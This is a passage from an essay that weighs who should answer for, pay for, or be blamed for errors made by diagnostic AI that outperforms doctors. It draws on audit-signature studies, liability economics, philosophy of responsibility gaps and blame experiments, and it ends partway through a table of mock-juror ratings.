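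The difference has at least two plausible explanations. American partners already had a lot to lose, since their regulator could penalise them personally and investors could sue. The United Kingdom doesn't allow class actions, so British partners probably had less to fear from the courts before the signature rule. The American rule was also weaker. The partner still signs the audit report in the firm's name, while her own name goes on a separate form that the firm can file up to 35 days later. Accounting firms worried much less about legal liability under this arrangement, which also removes whatever psychological effect signing her own name has.

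Cunningham and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart, but they cite a study by Blay and colleagues that found no substantial change in quality after the Netherlands introduced personal signatures, so signing alone doesn't guarantee an improvement.

The studies measure what happens when a regulator publishes the name of an audit partner who is already accountable to her firm and, in America, to a regulator and the courts. They don't show that partners would work as well if they had nothing to lose, but the results are still discouraging for anyone who expects a name on a document to make much difference to its quality.

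An audit partner also has more power over the work than the clinic's doctor does. Carcello and Li, quoted in Cooley's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report*, suggest that greater accountability may lead a partner and her team to do more work. If the partner is nervous, she can order another test of the accounts. The doctor can spend longer on a scan if her queue allows it, but she can't order another test of the software.

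Even when someone has that power, their extra work may be defensive. American accounting firms warned that partners would order unnecessary procedures to protect themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier research in which pressure on auditors raised costs without necessarily making audits more effective. Naming people can also distort an employer's decisions. *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, by Deng, Kim and Ye, uses a theoretical model to show that a firm may match partners to clients less well, reducing quality, to keep publicity from advancing the partners' careers.

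### Who should bear the cost?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for putting the cost of accidents on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party who can prevent them at the lowest cost. In a clinic, that is whoever can most cheaply reduce the number of errors that reach patients.

Suppose the software gets 3% of 10,000 scans wrong and each error costs $1,000. Better validation, which means testing the software more thoroughly on the clinic's own patients and fixing the faults found, would cut the error rate to 2.5%, preventing 50 errors and saving $50,000. If the clinic bears the loss from errors, it gains by validating as long as that costs less than $50,000. At a cost of $20,000, it comes out $30,000 ahead. If patients bear the loss, the clinic saves $20,000 by not validating, and its patients are $50,000 worse off.

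Now suppose that the doctor bears the loss but can't alter the software or pay for validation. She owes $1,000 for every software error she lets through, but nothing for a correct reading she changes to a wrong one, perhaps because nobody traces those mistakes to her. If she corrects 40% of errors and makes 2% of correct readings wrong, like the reviewer in the earlier example, reviewing every scan cuts her bill from $300,000 to $180,000. But the errors she introduces cost other people $194,000, which is $74,000 more than she saves.

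Charging her for those errors as well would remove her reason to interfere, but it would not improve the software. She would do best to sign everything unread and owe $300,000. A doctor who understood this would want about that much in extra pay before taking the job, so the clinic would bear the loss anyway. Gersen and Stephenson, who write about public officials, use the term "over-accountability" for problems of this type, in which holding people to account can distort their decisions and leave the public worse off.

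Other people partly control even the doctor's alertness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that automation bias depends on the system's design, which the provider controls, and on motivation and working conditions, which the organisation using the system controls. If she accepts wrong readings because she has two hundred to sign before lunch, the clinic can fix that more easily than she can.

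The cheapest avoider also varies with the error. The clinic is well placed to discover that the software does badly on its own scanner, but the developer is better placed to deal with a rare tumour that the software misses ten times a year at each of a hundred clinics. If each miss cost $1,000, which is far too low for a tumour, a single clinic would spend at most $10,000 a year to prevent its ten misses, while a developer who bore the loss from all 1,000 would spend up to $1 million. In practice a court may struggle to tell who could have prevented an error most cheaply, especially when the developer knows the software and the clinic knows the patients. Contracts can help, since a clinic that has to pay for errors can demand a better product or a lower price.

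Someone who favours holding a named person accountable could object that a firm is only as careful as the people in it, and that a fine paid from a large company's profits may never affect the manager who decided to skip validation. That is a good reason for the company to tie that manager's pay or position to the software's error rate, but not a reason to penalise the doctor, who made no decision about validation.

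### Paying for harm without putting a person at risk

Liability gives people less reason to take care when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Lawyers call this the *judgment-proof problem*, and the economist Steven Shavell analysed it. Suppose a small developer has $1 million in assets, and its software has a 1% chance each year of a failure that would do $10 million of harm. A $30,000 test would remove the risk. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, so the test is worth its cost. But the developer can lose at most $1 million, so its own expected loss is only $10,000 a year, and it is better off skipping the test.

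An individual doctor usually has far less money than the firms that make and buy the software, so she is a poor source of compensation, and raising damages beyond what she can pay doesn't add to her caution. The threat of losing her career can still make her more careful. That gives some support to personal consequences such as losing a licence, but again only for conduct she could have changed.

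Insurance can pay injured people without putting anyone's savings or career at risk. If a clinic's policy covers every misread scan, the family of a patient whose tumour was missed gets paid whether or not the doctor was careless, and even if no doctor signed the report. Compensation is therefore a weak reason to require that a named person be accountable.

The effect of insurance on incentives depends on the premium. If the small developer paid the same premium with or without the test, full cover would remove even its weak reason to run it. If the insurer charged $100,000 without the test and almost nothing with it, the developer would gain about $70,000 by testing. But the developer might not buy the policy voluntarily, since $100,000 is far more than its expected loss of $10,000, so the incentive may work only where cover is compulsory. The insurer must also be able to tell good software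 from bad, which is difficult for a new product with no claims history.

The incentive argument therefore supports consequences for whoever can change the error rate: the developer who can retrain the software, the clinic that can test it or stop using it, and the managers who make those decisions. It applies to the doctor only if she has the time, information and authority to improve on the results the clinic would get without her.

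## Do people who are harmed need a human being to answer to them?

Suppose an insurer has paid the family of the patient whose tumour the software missed, and nothing the doctor tells them could prevent another error. They may still want to know what happened, or to hear someone admit that it should not have happened. If they are entitled to that, accountability has a value that a lower error rate can't replace.

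*Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation. The slide states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. This conclusion follows only if people are owed someone they can hold accountable, and if that matters more than whatever the computer does better.

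### Resentment, demands and answers

The usual starting point is P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but only the contempt gives you reason to resent him. Strawson used the term *reactive attitudes* for resentment, gratitude and similar responses to the good will, ill will or indifference people show one another. He contrasted them with an objective attitude, in which we treat someone as a problem to manage or cure. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the importance of reactive attitudes is still one of the main disputes about AI and responsibility.

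The software had no attitude towards the patient for the family to resent, though they may be furious with it. They can resent the clinic's managers if the managers skipped testing to save money, because that shows how little they cared. But if the managers tested the software thoroughly and it was the best option available, then on Strawson's account the family has nobody to resent, whoever signed the report. His account explains why software can't replace a person as the target of resentment, but it doesn't show that someone deserves resentment for every harm.

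Stephen Darwall, in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), asks what gives people the standing to make demands of each other. If a man is standing on your foot, you could tell him that you are in pain and that he can end it, or you could tell him to get off because he has no right to be there. In the second case, you claim authority over him and assume that he can recognise it. If a patient reports an error to the clinic's software, the software might revise its reading. But it would be using her report as information, as the man might use the news that you are in pain, without recognising that it owed her anything.

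In *Answering for Crime* (2007), Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, distinguishes responsibility, which he treats as answering to someone for something, from liability. A defendant with a good justification or excuse escapes liability, but she still has to offer it. The clinic's managers could likewise have to answer to the family even if they aren't liable. The family doesn't know whether anyone was careless, and hearing the managers explain what they did is one way to find out.

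### A right to a human decision

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka considers whether human fallibility is a reason to hand important decisions to machines. She argues that doing so risks degrading human dignity, even if an AI system always reaches the same conclusions as human experts.

Susienka's argument relies on what Darwall (1977) called *recognition respect*, the respect people are owed simply because they are persons. She thinks that when a judge imposes a life sentence or an official refuses to fund a life-saving treatment, someone must "bear the moral weight" of the decision. That person has to understand what the decision means for this particular life, endorse it and communicate it. Her main examples are doctors and judges, who already have duties to the people they decide about. A doctor who passes on a machine's conclusion without making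 it her own fails in those duties, even if the conclusion is correct.

Susienka also thinks delegation harms the people who delegate. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to the defendant in front of her has a reason to keep asking whether the law is right. If a machine imposed the same sentences, fewer people would have to face that question.

Part of Susienka's argument seems too strong. She objects that AI judges people by statistics about others, when each person deserves a judgment about their own case. But a doctor who reads a scan also relies on what she learned from other patients, and she may never meet the person whose scan it is. A few minutes of her attention, which the patient knows nothing about, don't seem to give the patient much recognition. The doctor who breaks the news and discusses treatment can give far more, whether a person or a machine read the scan. Susienka's argument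 is therefore more convincing for sentencing someone or refusing treatment than for finding a tumour.

Susienka concludes that people have a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and leaves it to public debate to settle which ones. The legal philosopher John Tasioulas also defends such a right. She lists the legal scholar Aziz Huq as another advocate, but his article *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) mainly criticizes the idea. Huq examines several possible justifications, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, and finds that none supports a general right. He usually prefers a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine decision.

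Susienka does not treat the right as absolute. She accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who have suffered from biased courts might reasonably prefer an AI judge. She insists only that something is lost, so she and Huq disagree partly about how much that loss matters.

### The wish for someone to punish

Some people who are harmed want someone to be punished, as well as an answer. In his 2016 article *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, John Danaher argues that robots will frustrate this common desire. When an agent causes harm, people look for someone who deserves to suffer for it, either that agent or whoever is responsible for it. As robots act more independently, they will cause more of the harm. But robots lack the moral capacities that blame requires, and their makers often can't foresee what they will do. People will therefore look for someone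 to punish when no one deserves it, which Danaher calls a *retribution gap*.

He holds that people deserve punishment only if they intended the harm, were recklessly indifferent to it or were grossly negligent. So a gap can remain even when someone was at fault. A developer who was a little careless might owe the family money without deserving retribution.

Danaher points out that compensating people is the easier problem, because a company or an insurance fund can pay even when no one is at fault. But a rule that requires payment without fault can't make anyone deserve punishment.

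Danaher's evidence that people want retribution is fairly strong. People tend to see agents behind events, they punish rule-breakers in experiments even when doing so leaves them worse off, and they generally base punishments on what the offender deserves rather than on what would deter others. But none of this shows that anyone should satisfy the desire. Danaher acknowledges that he is describing a mismatch between what people want and what theories of punishment allow, and he doesn't offer it as an objection to robots.

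*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) challenges the intuitions behind the gap with a debunking argument, which explains where a belief comes from in a way that weakens the reason to trust it. In *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?* (2022), Kiener also asks whether people should satisfy the desire to blame or overcome it, and suggests that losing answerability, which need not involve blame, could be the more serious loss. That seems right for the clinic, where making a doctor sign reports so that grieving families have somebody to punish would not make her deserve the punishment.

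### Could it be better if nobody is responsible?

Most writers on responsibility gaps assume that the gaps are bad. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some are welcome. He starts from *tragic choices*, in which a person can't meet one moral obligation without sacrificing another. A doctor with time to save only one of two patients may choose as well as anyone could and still feel that she has failed the other. Danaher borrows an explanation from Bernard Williams, who held that moral conflicts are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. You stop believing that you were married on a Friday once you learn that it was a Saturday, but you may go on wanting a summer in New York after choosing a holiday in Aruba instead. In a moral conflict, the obligation you don't meet similarly remains.

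According to Danaher, people cope with such choices in three ways. They can persuade themselves that there was no real conflict, which is comforting but false. They can accept responsibility and live with the guilt, which also exposes them to unfair blame from anyone who would have chosen differently. Or they can delegate the choice, but then the burden usually falls on someone else. Social media companies, for example, employ moderators to look at disturbing posts so that users don't have to, and the work can be traumatic. A machine could make these decisions without suffering. A review in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives moderation as an example of when handing such decisions to a machine might be worthwhile, provided the machine does the job equally well.

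Danaher claims only that delegation to machines is sometimes better, and recognises that people who delegate too readily may lose the ability to make moral decisions themselves. He and Susienka disagree mainly about the burden of making such decisions. She thinks that nobody should decide another person's fate without feeling anything, and that the person concerned is owed a decision-maker who feels the weight of the decision. Danaher thinks this feeling also burdens the decision-maker, and that a society may have good reason to reduce that burden.

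Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) imagine a government that can have either officials or an AI system decide who receives financial aid. Both make the same number and kinds of errors, and each error denies someone money they are due. If the officials decide, some of them will also be responsible for wronging an applicant, which is bad for those officials. Being responsible may bring punishment or guilt, but Munch and colleagues think it is bad even without those effects. Their argument doesn't depend on tragic choices or on anyone's feelings.

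Munch and colleagues illustrate this with a parent whose daughter, Anna, is in hospital after a fight with a woman named Dora. One woman attacked and the other defended herself, but nobody will ever learn who did which. The parent should still hope that Anna wasn't the attacker. If that is because a life goes worse when it contains wrongdoing, the government has a reason to prefer the AI system, whose errors would involve no wrongdoer. They call this a *pro tanto* reason, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh.

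One objection is that the officials would also lose the chance to be responsible for getting things right. Munch and colleagues reply that avoiding wrongdoing can matter more. They compare someone who handles two job applications correctly with someone who handles three correctly but rejects a fourth out of racial prejudice. If right and wrong decisions counted equally, the two records would be equally good, yet most people would rather have the first. The example is persuasive for prejudice, but less so for an official's honest mistakes.

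### Two services

These arguments are easier to weigh when the machine is better. Suppose a public body must choose between two services. In the first, people make the decisions and get 8% wrong, but each person can explain their own decisions. In the second, a machine makes the decisions and gets 3% wrong, but nobody can explain its decisions or answer for them.

If each error counts as 1 unit of harm and a victim who gets no answer suffers a further *a* units, the first service does 80 units of harm and the second does 30 × (1 + *a*). The first is better only if *a* is greater than 1⅔, so going without an answer would have to be much worse than the error itself. That is hard to believe of a missed cancer, but easier to believe of a small wrong, such as a fine sent to the wrong address, where the victim may mind the fine less than being unable to reach anyone about it.

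On Susienka's view, the people whose cases the machine decides correctly lose something too. If each of the 1,000 people loses *r* units by not having a human decision, and we leave *a* aside, the machine does 30 + 1,000 × *r* units of harm. The first service is then better if *r* is greater than 0.05, or one twentieth of the harm of an error. A loss of that size is plausible for someone facing a life sentence, but it seems far too large for someone whose scan is correctly reported as clear, since one twentieth of the harm of a missed cancer is still a lot. Susienka might object to including dignity in a calculation, but anyone who accepts that AI is sometimes the best option overall has to compare the loss of dignity with the harm of errors somehow.

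The sums also leave out the possibility of correcting errors. A woman who knows why an official refused her a benefit can show that he misread her income and get the decision reversed. If explanations allowed victims to overturn more than 62.5% of the human errors in the first service, fewer than 30 would remain. That is fewer than the second service would leave if nobody could overturn the machine's errors. This is a strong argument for giving reasons in decisions about benefits or visas, but a much weaker one when a missed tumour has been growing for a year.

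Danaher's argument supports using the machine only for tragic decisions, where every choice fails someone. Reading a scan usually isn't one, because the tumour is either there or not. It's less clear what a 3% error rate would mean for a decision that is tragic, such as who gets the last ventilator, since any choice would fail someone.

The argument from wrongdoing adds to the machine's advantage, but perhaps only slightly, because a careful person who makes an honest mistake isn't at fault. If 10 of the 80 human errors came from carelessness, the machine would spare the staff 10 wrongs. But it would also take away their responsibility for 920 correct decisions. If making correct decisions is good for the staff, each wrong would have to outweigh 92 of them for the staff to gain overall.

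Both arguments mainly concern the people who would otherwise decide, and do nothing for the machine's 30 victims. A gap can also benefit people who should be held responsible. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use the term *agency laundering* for cases where someone obscures their own responsibility by letting a technology act and uses it to keep others from demanding an account. A clinic would be doing this if it bought untested software and told families that the algorithm had decided.

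### Someone who answers for the machine

As a third option, the public body could use the machine and appoint someone to answer for using it. There would still be 30 errors, but each victim would have someone to question. The appointee might be responsible for wrongdoing, which Munch and colleagues would count as a disadvantage, but it would affect one person who has accepted the job and has some control over how the machine is used.

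Her answer could still tell the family little, because she can't explain why the software read this scan as clear. A doctor who misread it might tell them that she mistook the tumour for a blood vessel, or she might only be able to say that she didn't see it. But when the family ask why this happened, they may also be asking whether anyone was careless and why the clinic exposed their relative to this risk. The person who answers for the software can answer both questions if she knows how the clinic tested it, how often it fails and what the alternative was.

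People who have been harmed may want acknowledgement, repair or assurance about the future, as well as reasons. An insurer can provide repair. Acknowledgement has to come from someone who can regret what happened, so an apology printed by the software would mean little. That person need not be the one who read the scan. A manager can acknowledge that the clinic chose to rely on the software and that the patient was harmed as a result. She can also offer more assurance than a doctor could, if she has the power to change or end the clinic's use of the software.

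Much depends on whether she has that power, because a family who only hears her read out a prepared statement will reasonably feel that they are still talking to nobody. If she can reopen the case, have a specialist take a fresh look at the scan and pass the result to the developer, their complaint can change something even though nobody can explain the original output. Similarly, for someone refused a benefit, she can have an official decide the claim again from the beginning, which partly makes up for the missing explanation.

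This arrangement wouldn't satisfy Susienka. She wants someone to take up every decision about every person, including the correct ones, but this manager answers for the system and meets only the people who complain. Every patient would still lose *r*. Having 50 fewer errors in 1,000 seems to justify that loss for scans, but it may not for prison sentences.

### What patients want

An international survey reported in *Endoscopist and Patients' Values and Preferences on Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopy* (Ahmad, de Groof and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,237 people whether, when AI assists a physician, "the physician should always remain responsible for the decision", and 1,142 (92.3%) agreed. The question was about responsibility rather than oversight, but the paper's abstract describes the result as support for oversight. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues,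 2026) likewise reports that 92.3% of patients considered it necessary to have oversight by an endoscopist, someone who examines the inside of the body with a camera on a tube.

Someone could want a doctor to be responsible for a decision without having a view on how closely the doctor should check the machine's output. The question also assumed that a physician was making the decision with AI as an assistant. It didn't ask whether people would accept more errors in return for a responsible physician. Only 27.8% of respondents thought AI could diagnose better than an experienced endoscopist, so most probably weren't imagining a machine that outperforms the doctor.

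Ahmad and colleagues recruited the respondents through an online research platform in 2023, and about half were under 31. Only a quarter were current or former gastroenterology patients, though their answers didn't differ significantly from the others'. The survey didn't set out to study people harmed by an AI error, who might want something different.

The survey also asked who should be liable if an endoscopist using AI makes an error. 45.3% of respondents chose the endoscopist, 31.6% the hospital and 18% the manufacturer. Many people who wanted the physician to remain responsible for the decision would therefore hold someone else liable for the error. In a parallel survey of 476 endoscopists, about 56% chose the endoscopist and only 8% the hospital.

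Even a better survey wouldn't settle what patients are owed. Some respondents may want a responsible physician because they believe doctors make fewer mistakes, a reason that no longer applies if the machine is better. Others may value a human decision for its own sake, but if a clinic adopts a less accurate service to please them, patients who would have preferred the more accurate one will also suffer the extra errors. Some polls also show support for replacing people. Susienka mentions one from 2021 in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some of their legislators with AI, and few people who cite the 92.3% would accept that as proof that legislators should be replaced.

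People's preferences still matter in practice because patients can refuse an examination. If enough people avoided screening because no doctor would answer for the result, the more accurate service could find fewer cancers.

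## Who is at fault, and who gets blamed, when the better machine errs unchecked?

A manager who answers to the family for a missed tumour may have no wrongdoing to admit. Her clinic chose the software because it made fewer errors than the doctors, and stopped having doctors check each scan because the checks added more errors than they removed. If both decisions were right, it is hard to say what anyone should have done differently. The reasoning has four steps:

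1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they were at fault.
2. It is not a fault to choose the most reliable of the available ways to do a job.
3. It is not a fault to leave out a review that would add errors.
4. So if the people involved did nothing else wrong, none of them is to blame for the errors that remain.

In the earlier figures, the software misreads 300 scans in 10,000, the doctors alone would misread 500, and the software with a doctor checking it would misread 374. The clinic knows that about 300 patients will get a wrong result, and that either alternative would harm more people if the errors are equally serious.

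### From unpredictable machines to better ones

This *no-fault argument* differs from the one that started the debate about responsibility gaps. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) traces that debate to a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias. He argued that people can be responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it, and that nobody can do this with a machine that changes its own rules as it learns. He concluded that society has to give up either learning machines or holding people responsible for what the machines do. Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in 2007.

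Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, recounts one of Matthias's examples, in which software for diagnosing lung cancer minimizes missed cancers by accepting more false alarms. Some healthy people then suffer distress, expense and the side effects of treatment they didn't need, and Matthias thinks nobody is responsible for this harm.

But people who use an unpredictable machine usually know that it is unpredictable. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares them to an army officer who gives a weapon to a child soldier. The officer can't control what the child does, yet if the child kills civilians, most people would hold the officer responsible. Similarly, people may be at fault for using a machine when nobody could foresee what it would do.

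The clinic has a better defence than ignorance. It can predict roughly how many errors the software will make, though not which scans it will misread. Matthias's argument excuses people, even if they did something wrong, because they couldn't have known or prevented what happened. The no-fault argument justifies their conduct because they did what they should have done. An excuse based on ignorance gets weaker as engineers learn to predict and explain what software does, but the clinic would still be justified even if they could explain every reading.

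Writers on self-driving cars have often assumed that the cars will have fewer and less severe accidents than the average driver. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* makes this assumption because otherwise the cars would probably not be acceptable on the road and the question of responsibility wouldn't arise.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people use "responsibility gap" for at least four different problems. Matthias was writing about what they call the *culpability gap*, in which nobody can legitimately be blamed. This is the gap that machine superiority affects most directly, because it removes a fault that someone might otherwise have committed.

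A *moral accountability gap* exists when people can't explain to one another why something happened, as when a doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. It comes mainly from software that nobody can interpret and chains of decisions that nobody can follow. Neither problem gets worse when the software diagnoses better than the doctor, but its better performance gives her a good reason to use it even though she can't explain it. Giubilini points out that she can give the patient that reason.

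The *public accountability gap* arises when citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. Officials who met applicants in person used to have considerable discretion. Software moves much of it to programmers and data analysts, often in private companies, whose work the public can't easily examine. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors who could not or would not explain errors in the systems that some American states used to allocate welfare benefits. Better performance doesn't close this gap, because a company can be just as secretive about an accurate system as about a bad one.

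The *active responsibility gap* concerns the duty to prevent harm. Some people don't realise they have this duty, such as a technology manager who believes that her product's side effects are not her concern. Others know their duty but lack the training or the strength of character to carry it out under pressure. A machine's superiority could widen this gap, because people have less reason to look for faults in software with an excellent record.

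A clinic that defends itself by saying that its software performs better than the doctors addresses only whether it is culpable. It has not explained the software's reading, opened its contracts to inspection or shown that anyone was looking for faults.

### Can blame be traced to an earlier choice?

Several philosophers deny that AI creates a responsibility gap. Giubilini summarises two of their arguments. Daniel Tigard holds that it is fair to hold people who use AI accountable because they help to cause the outcome. He adds that human decisions are often opaque too, for instance when a doctor has a bias she isn't aware of, and that people still hold doctors responsible. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer treat a system's opacity as one more thing people should consider before deciding to use it. Johannes Himmelreich, writing about autonomous weapons, rejects the assumption that commanders have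 no control over whether the weapons do harm.

These arguments make a strong case that somebody must answer for the machine, but a weaker one that somebody deserves blame. Giubilini concludes that AI leaves no responsibility gap in medicine only if a doctor's responsibility means having to explain herself, which she may have to do even when she is not blameworthy. In that sense of responsibility, those who deny the gap can be right even if the no-fault argument is also right.

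Philosophers often establish blame by *tracing*, which means basing responsibility for a later harm on an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but she is to blame for the crash because she chose to drive after drinking. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* applies the idea to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and badly injures a cyclist. He can't control the car during the seizure, but he knew the risk when he got in. The paper argues that commanders who deploy autonomous weapons and people who travel in self-driving cars are responsible in the same way. They can't predict a particular accident, but they know what kinds of accident are possible and go ahead anyway.

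Tracing also covers *culpable ignorance*. If the man who pressed the treadmill button had ignored a warning sign, he would be to blame for the fall because of that earlier failure. A clinic manager who doesn't know that the software does badly with the clinic's new scanner is in the same position if she could have found out with a simple test.

But tracing establishes blame only if the earlier choice was wrong. Suppose the man with epilepsy has to make the journey, so he gives his keys to a friend who drives more safely than he does, and the friend has an unavoidable accident. He chose the driver, he knew any driver can have an accident, and this accident would not have happened without his choice. He still seems blameless, because he chose the safer driver. A clinic that gives its scans to the more accurate reader has the same defence.

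The paper's principle that people who take a risk are responsible for it is therefore too broad if "responsible" means "to blame". The paper allows that nobody may be to blame when the harm was unforeseeable. The clinic's case suggests that this may also be true when everyone involved foresaw the harm and was right to go ahead.

### Faults that a better machine doesn't remove

The no-fault argument applies only if nobody did anything else wrong, and there are many ways to misuse good software.

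A clinic might use the software on cases outside the range of its tests. If the software was tested on adults and the clinic then uses it on children, the clinic no longer has evidence that it reads scans more reliably than doctors do. Average accuracy can also hide cases where the software is less reliable, as with the small group of patients whose scans the doctors read more accurately. Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, think that society must both reduce the total risk from a technology and minimise the risk to each person. A clinic that looked only at the total risk would neglect the duty to minimise the risk to each patient.

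A manager might also ignore a warning. If other clinics report that the software misses a certain rare tumour and she never opens the message, she is at fault for not knowing. If she had read it, she could have sent patients with suspicious symptoms to a specialist.

Failing to monitor the software is also a fault, though the blame is harder to connect to a particular patient. Suppose a clinic reads 1,000 scans a month, and a change to its scanner doubles the software's error rate from 3% to 6%, which is worse than the doctors' rate. A monthly check would reveal the problem after 30 extra errors. Without one, the clinic makes 360 extra errors in a year, 330 of which monitoring would have prevented. But the software would have misread about 30 scans a month anyway, and nobody may be able to tell which. A patient whose scan was misread in June knows only that there is an even chance monitoring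 would have prevented the error.

Keeping no record is a different sort of fault. If there is no record of which version of the software read a scan, or who approved it for that kind of patient, nobody can find out whether there were other faults. The missing record didn't cause the software to miss the tumour, so it isn't a reason to blame anyone for that. But it does wrong the family, by taking away their chance to find out what went wrong.

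When several people are at fault in small ways, the result can look like a responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design had weaknesses. Many people deserved some blame, but it was hard to say how much each deserved. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*. Modern software also involves many parties, including the developer, the data supplier, the clinic and the regulator, so many apparent responsibility gaps are probably cases of this problem.

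### When nobody did anything wrong

Suppose a clinic has none of these faults. It tested the software on its own patients, including the small groups, and it monitors the results and keeps full records. A patient then dies of a tumour that the software missed, and an inquiry finds nothing that anyone should have done differently.

Lang and colleagues, whom Giubilini discusses, would object that the software can be better than the doctors and still not be good enough. Patients might be entitled to a minimum level of accuracy that neither the doctors nor the software reaches. If the clinic could cheaply have cut its error rate from 3% to 1% by running a second, independent program, it can't defend itself just by pointing to the doctors' 5%. Giubilini suggests that the health system, which decides how much time and money to spend on diagnosis, might have a duty to provide more than the software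 can offer. The no-fault argument therefore depends on what options the clinic had, and someone may be at fault for limiting them. But no health system can spend without limit on every scan, so the objection doesn't show that someone is always to blame.

Simpson and Müller compare AI to bridges and buildings, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. People accept that nobody is culpable for those collapses, and the two would accept the same for AI if the risk of failure were as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that the comparison assumes what is in dispute, because it is unclear whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI as they do for bridges. Their objection is a good reason to doubt a real clinic's claim to have met the standard, but not to blame a clinic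 that did everything it reasonably could.

The clinic shouldn't be indifferent to the death just because no one is to blame. Giubilini uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. It would be strange for the driver to feel nothing or to refuse to speak to the parents, and he should at least apologise and explain what happened. Kiener goes further and sees an abundance of this kind of responsibility around AI where others see a gap. People can also achieve some of the aims of blame without blaming anyone. According to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a programmer may be able to stop an error from happening again without anyone being punished, and a funeral affirms the worth of the person who died even when no one is blamed.

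Nobody is to blame in this case, but that doesn't leave a responsibility gap. A careful doctor who misreads a difficult scan is blameless too, and few people would call that a gap. The error was bad luck, though there is still a duty to explain it. But a low error rate doesn't show that nobody was at fault for a particular error. The family can't tell this case from one in which a manager ignored a warning, and the clinic may not be able to either until somebody investigates.

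### The nearest human

People often assign blame before any inquiry has finished, and it often falls on whoever was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

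One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. All 228 people aboard died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that blaming them leaves out the role of automation, which had given them little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

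*Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes similar reactions to the first deaths involving partly automated cars. After a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in 2016 and killed its driver, a rumour spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence of this. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, both the car and its back-up driver reacted too late. Prosecutors cleared Uber of criminal charges, while the press focused on how distracted the driver had been.

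Awad and colleagues asked people to read about invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it, on a scale from 0 to 100.

In some versions, the main driver was steering safely and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. People rated the driver who made the mistake about 64 points higher than the other, and whether that driver was human made little difference. In other versions, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver did nothing, so both were at fault. Here people blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine. The first study had 786 participants, and a second with 382 found almost the same difference.

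The difference arose because people went easier on the machine when a human was involved. When both drivers were machines, the machine side scored 68. A machine main driver with a human back-up scored 57 for the same behaviour. In the second study, a machine driving alone scored 76. This suggests that the public may still have someone to blame when no human takes part, because the ratings for the machine covered both the car and the company that made it.

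The size of the effect is uncertain. In the largest study, with 2,000 participants, people blamed the human only 2.6 points more than the machine. But the experiments may understate the unfairness in real crashes, since a person who has been watching a machine for an hour often can't take over in a second or two. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) reports that people hold drivers responsible even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided.

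### Doctors who disagree with AI

A driver and an automated car can both fail to act, but a doctor usually has to decide whether to follow the machine's advice. Several experiments have tested how potential jurors judge that decision.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) analyses the answers of 1,356 American adults, out of 2,000 recruited, after excluding people who failed comprehension checks and a few others. Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

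Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German doctors. The table shows the average ratings from the two American groups. Higher numbers mean the decision seemed more reasonable.

| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | Tobia and colleagues | Tacconelli and colleagues |
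|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| High | High | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Standard | High | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| High | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 |

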